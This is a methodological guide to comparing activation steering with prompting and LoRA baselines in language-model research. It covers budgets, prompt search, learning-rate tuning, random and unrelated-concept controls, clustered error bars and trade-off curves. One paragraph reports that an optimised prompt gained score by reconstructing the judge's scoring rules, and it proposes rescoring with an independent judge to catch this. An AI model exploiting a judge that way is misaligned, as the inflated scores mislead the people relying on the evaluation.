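The easiest budget to equalise is the number of settings tried, such as 20 prompts against 20 combinations of layer and coefficient. This gives each method a similar number of chances to score well by luck. An equal compute budget allows each method the same GPU time, tokens or money, which matters because a LoRA training run usually uses more compute than testing one coefficient. An equal effort budget allows the same hours of human work on writing, labelling and debugging. Developers often care most about effort, but it is the hardest to record. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* gives every method the same rank, which does not equalise settings tried, compute or effort.

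These budgets lead to different conclusions in *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), which compared two ways of searching for prompts on 24 tasks where a model must infer an instruction from examples. Both methods had a language model propose prompts and kept those that scored best. One also used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the prompts.

| Search | Score | GPU hours | Cost |
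|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 30 epochs | 44.3 | 2.76 | $1.10 |
| Simple, 100 epochs | 48.6 | 14.74 | $5.90 |
| With reinforcement learning, 30 epochs | 48.7 | 6.65 | $9.98 |

With the same number of epochs, reinforcement learning scored 4.4 points higher than the simple search. The simple search matched it after 100 epochs, which took more than twice the GPU time but cost 41% less because it could run on a cheaper GPU. A team would therefore prefer reinforcement learning if it equalised epochs or GPU hours, but would prefer the simple search or call it a tie if it equalised money. None of these figures includes the human effort of setting up training.

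The number of concepts can also change which method needs more tuning. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains vectors that learn their own coefficient, so they need no coefficient search afterwards. The paper estimates that finding good training settings takes up to 768 extra training runs, while the older approach tries 14 coefficients for every vector. The new approach therefore needs far more tuning for one vector, but for 500 vectors the older approach needs 7,000 trials. The paper puts the break-even point at about 55 vectors, but this assumes that a training run takes no more compute than testing one coefficient, so the true figure is probably higher.

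A paper should report the number of settings tried, the compute used and an estimate of the human hours spent on each method. It should give every method the same amount of whichever of these is scarce in the problem it addresses. It is better still to show how each method's score rises with the budget, because readers can then compare the methods within their own limits.

### Start with a prompt

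In *On representation steering* (July 2025), Zhengxuan Wu advised researchers to "Always start with a simple (i.e., prompting) baseline." Wu also criticised papers for calling steering efficient without calculating the overhead of a prompt. The post puts the extra computation for a 50-token prompt in a 16,000-token context at 0.0001% in its text and 0.008% in a table, both negligible. Wu estimates that a vector takes up about 0.02% of the memory needed for a 4,096-token context, and a rank-8 LoRA about 0.39%.

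*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a 2026 conference paper, cites and follows this advice. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write an instruction for each concept, averaging about 93 tokens. They checked their version of this baseline on Gemma-2 9B, where it scored 1.079, close to the 1.075 in AxBench. Their own method, PrOSV, steers only a few tokens of the user's request. The table shows its best version on the AxBench scale.

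| Model | Prompt | PrOSV | Best earlier steering method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.698 | 0.803 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.075 | 0.905 | 0.892 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.060 | 1.102 | 0.947 |

The prompt column shows that PrOSV clearly loses to prompting on the 9B model. If that column were left out, the results would look like a steady advance on all three models.

The paper also follows Wu's advice about compute. It calculates that a 100-token steering prompt accounts for about 84% of the compute needed to process the input when the user's request is 20 tokens long, but less than 1% when the request is 16,000 tokens long. Prompting therefore adds significant compute for a service that handles millions of very short requests, but little for one that processes long documents.

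The researchers tuned PrOSV more than prompting. They used one model-written prompt for each concept, but chose PrOSV's training settings from a grid of up to 192 combinations on the Gemma models. They scored the combinations on three development concepts, some of which were also in the test.

### Building a stronger prompt

A team can improve on a single draft with a simple search. The team gives a language model the concept's description and the shared examples, asks for 20 different prompts, tries each on the development requests and keeps the best. More elaborate software may not be necessary. Across six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, Chen found that a search of this kind matched the average accuracy of GEPA, one of the prompt optimisers described in the first section, with 55% fewer trial runs and at 32% lower cost. Scores on individual tasks sometimes differed widely, and GEPA scored six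 points higher on one question-answering task. On another task, Chen gave the simple search a much longer run after a short one did badly, which slightly inflates its average.

Prompt search can compete with training a model's weights. In *GEPA* (2025), the prompt optimiser scored 38.61% on an instruction-following test after 678 trial runs, while reinforcement learning scored 35.88% after 24,000.

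But search doesn't always help. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested four kinds of optimiser on a strong reasoning model and found no significant gains in accuracy. One search was also unstable, and its score on a financial task collapsed in three of five runs. Their searches were very small, with a budget of eight and usually 20 test examples, so a larger search might have found gains. Still, a team should always keep the original prompt as a candidate to fall back on if the search fails.

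An optimiser can also raise scores by exploiting how the judge scores answers. Yang and Li report that GEPA improved GPT-6's financial score by 0.14, although the two scores they print differ by 0.19. They attribute about 0.035 of the gain to the new prompt containing a partial reconstruction of the scoring rules, derived from feedback on failed answers. Rescoring with a second judge or human raters not used in the search would detect some of this effect. Steering results need the same check when the coefficient is chosen using a judge's scores.

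Researchers should repeat the search for every model and task. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that revisions that help on one benchmark often don't help on another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), one model started behind two others but did better than both once all three had optimised prompts. The main experiment in that paper took 141 optimisation runs and cost about $800, so most steering projects can afford a modest prompt search. All this evidence comes from tasks such as question answering, mathematics and chess, so it is unclear how much a search would help when the aim is to produce a personality trait or a writing style.

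### Building a strong LoRA baseline

For LoRA, the learning rate is the first setting to tune. Lee and colleagues varied it over three orders of magnitude and found that the best rates for two LoRA methods could differ tenfold. Only one of the 64 earlier papers they examined had considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many papers that tuned their settings reported only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search range included the optimum.

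*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* explains why plain LoRA does badly at a low learning rate. Plain LoRA's first updates are small, while a variant such as LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger. If the learning rate is low or the training is short, plain LoRA barely changes the model. Steering papers are especially likely to run into this problem because they often train on 10 to 72 examples, which can mean very few updates.

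A reasonable search would try seven learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, each about three times the last. If the best rate is at either end, the team should extend the range. It can then vary the rank, batch size and length of training around the best rates, and repeat the best configuration with several random seeds. If the amount of training data changes, the team should search again. The paper should report the score at every learning rate, since a curve that rises and then falls is good evidence that the search found the peak.

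### Controls

Comparing a method with the unsteered model shows whether it has any effect. Comparing it with a random vector of the same length shows whether the direction matters or whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. One random vector could be unusual, so researchers should use several. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five with fixed seeds and reports a main standardised effect between 4.84 and 5.06, whichever random vector is used for comparison.

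Random vectors are an easy control to beat, though, so a vector for an unrelated concept is a useful extra control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector for a task had an effect of 0.544 on a Qwen model, against 0.175 for a random direction. But three other structured directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665, so the effect does not seem specific to the task. On a Llama model, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.824, and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085. Testing only the random direction would have hidden this difference between the models.

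Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain in *SteerCheck* that a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. They tested a more demanding control, which randomly reverses some of the differences between paired examples before averaging them. But this control can end up close to the vector it is meant to test. Suppose three pairs give the differences (4, 0), (3, 1) and (5, −1), which average to (4, 0). Reversing the second difference changes the average to about (2, −0.7), which points in almost the same direction and, after rescaling, would have almost the same effect.

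In Luo and colleagues' main test, four of 320 such controls had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four pointed in nearly the same direction as it. The researchers therefore recommend publishing how similar each control is to the real vector. They also matched the controls by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

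Researchers also need to check the LLM judge against human ratings. The automatic judge in the same study failed this calibration, so the researchers treated the results that depended on it as descriptive only.

### The statistics

Suppose a team tests 50 concepts with 20 prompts each, which gives 1,000 scores. Scores for the same concept tend to be alike, because some concepts are harder than others. If two scores for the same concept have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is

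1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The 1,000 scores then give only as much information as about 149 independent ones (1,000 / 6.7), so the correct error bars are about 2.6 times (√6.7) as wide as those from a formula that treats every score as independent.

Adding more prompts per concept hardly helps. With 200 prompts for each of the 50 concepts, the 10,000 scores would be only as informative as about 165 independent ones, whereas 1,000 scores from 100 concepts with ten prompts each would be as informative as about 270. A team that can collect only 1,000 answers should therefore spread them over more concepts.

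Reported standard errors are often too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error on one reading test was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, because many questions shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

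Comparing methods concept by concept recovers some precision. In this invented example, each score is an average over 20 prompts.

| Concept | Steering | Prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple trees | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Fishing | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| HTML tags | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Court cases | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Christmas | 1.3 | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| Average | 1.02 | 1.14 | −0.12 |

HTML tags are hard for both methods, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared difficulty. The standard error of the last column is therefore 0.07, compared with about 0.25 if the two methods' scores came from unrelated concepts. The gap is still less than two standard errors, so five concepts are too few to settle the question.

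A bootstrap gives a confidence interval without assuming a particular distribution. The researcher draws five concepts at random from the table, allowing repeats, and keeps all the scores for each concept together. One draw might be apple trees, HTML tags twice, court cases and Christmas, for an average difference of −0.14. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. A study with 50 concepts would draw 50 each time. Drawing individual answers instead would treat them as independent again and make the interval too narrow. The library *evalci* (2026) includes a bootstrap that draws whole groups. It can also correct for the number of comparisons made, including any left out of the report.

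The same reasoning applies to PrOSV's win on the Qwen model. PrOSV led the prompt by 0.042 over 100 concepts, and the two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.338 and 0.240. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 0.041, so the lead could easily be chance. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would reduce the standard error to 0.030, which is still too large to establish a winner.

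Results also vary with the random seed. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* scored RePS on Gemma-2 9B with ten random splits of the test requests. The scores ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, with an average of 0.877 and a standard deviation of 0.021. The paper's own training scheme scored 0.886, slightly below the published RePS score of 0.892 and slightly above the ten-split average. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviation, so neither means much. These seeds changed only the split, and the paper's main AxBench results come from a single training seed. A fuller report would also repeat the training and the prompt search with different seeds.

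### Compare whole trade-off curves

Raising a steering method's coefficient usually strengthens the behaviour but also does more damage, so a single score can't describe the method. Researchers should plot both effects for every coefficient and compare methods at the same level of damage. The plot keeps them from choosing one convenient coefficient, and it shows whether steering wins at every level of damage or only at high levels. A prompt gives one point on the plot, or several if the team writes milder and more forceful versions. Researchers can also vary the minimum fluency that answers must meet, though this is a less complete check. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this and finds that its method's lead over other steering methods holds at several cutoffs.

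Raj chose the steering coefficient that changed behaviour most while keeping the drop in score on each of three knowledge and reasoning tests within a limit of one, three or five percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. On held-out data, 37.5% of the non-zero settings chosen under the one-point limit still changed the behaviour and met the limit, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five.

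The low figure at the one-point limit may partly reflect the size of the tests. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a test of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse. The true loss is zero, but the lower end of the 95% interval is about 1.1 points below zero, so this harmless setting would typically fail. A team that wants to guarantee a loss of less than one point needs a larger test. It also needs to test abilities that it did not use to choose the coefficient, because Raj found that settings within the limits could still damage such abilities.

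### A checklist for referees

| Question | Can a reader check it from the paper alone? |
|---|---|
| Does the paper state the problem and the tools each method may use? | Yes |
| Did every method use the same model, data and answer length? | Yes, if the paper lists all its settings |
| Did the team fix the concepts and measures in advance? | No, this needs a dated plan |
| Does the paper print the competing prompts in full? | Yes |
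| How many settings and prompts did the team really try? | No, this needs logs |
| Does the paper show LoRA's score at every learning rate? | Yes |
| Did the held-out set play no part in any choice? | Only partly, as code and logs are better evidence |
| Are there unsteered, random-vector and unrelated-concept controls? | Yes |
| Does the paper report every concept? | Yes for a public benchmark, otherwise no |
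| Do the error bars treat concepts as the unit, and does the paper report several seeds? | Yes |
| Does the paper show behaviour and damage at every coefficient? | Yes |
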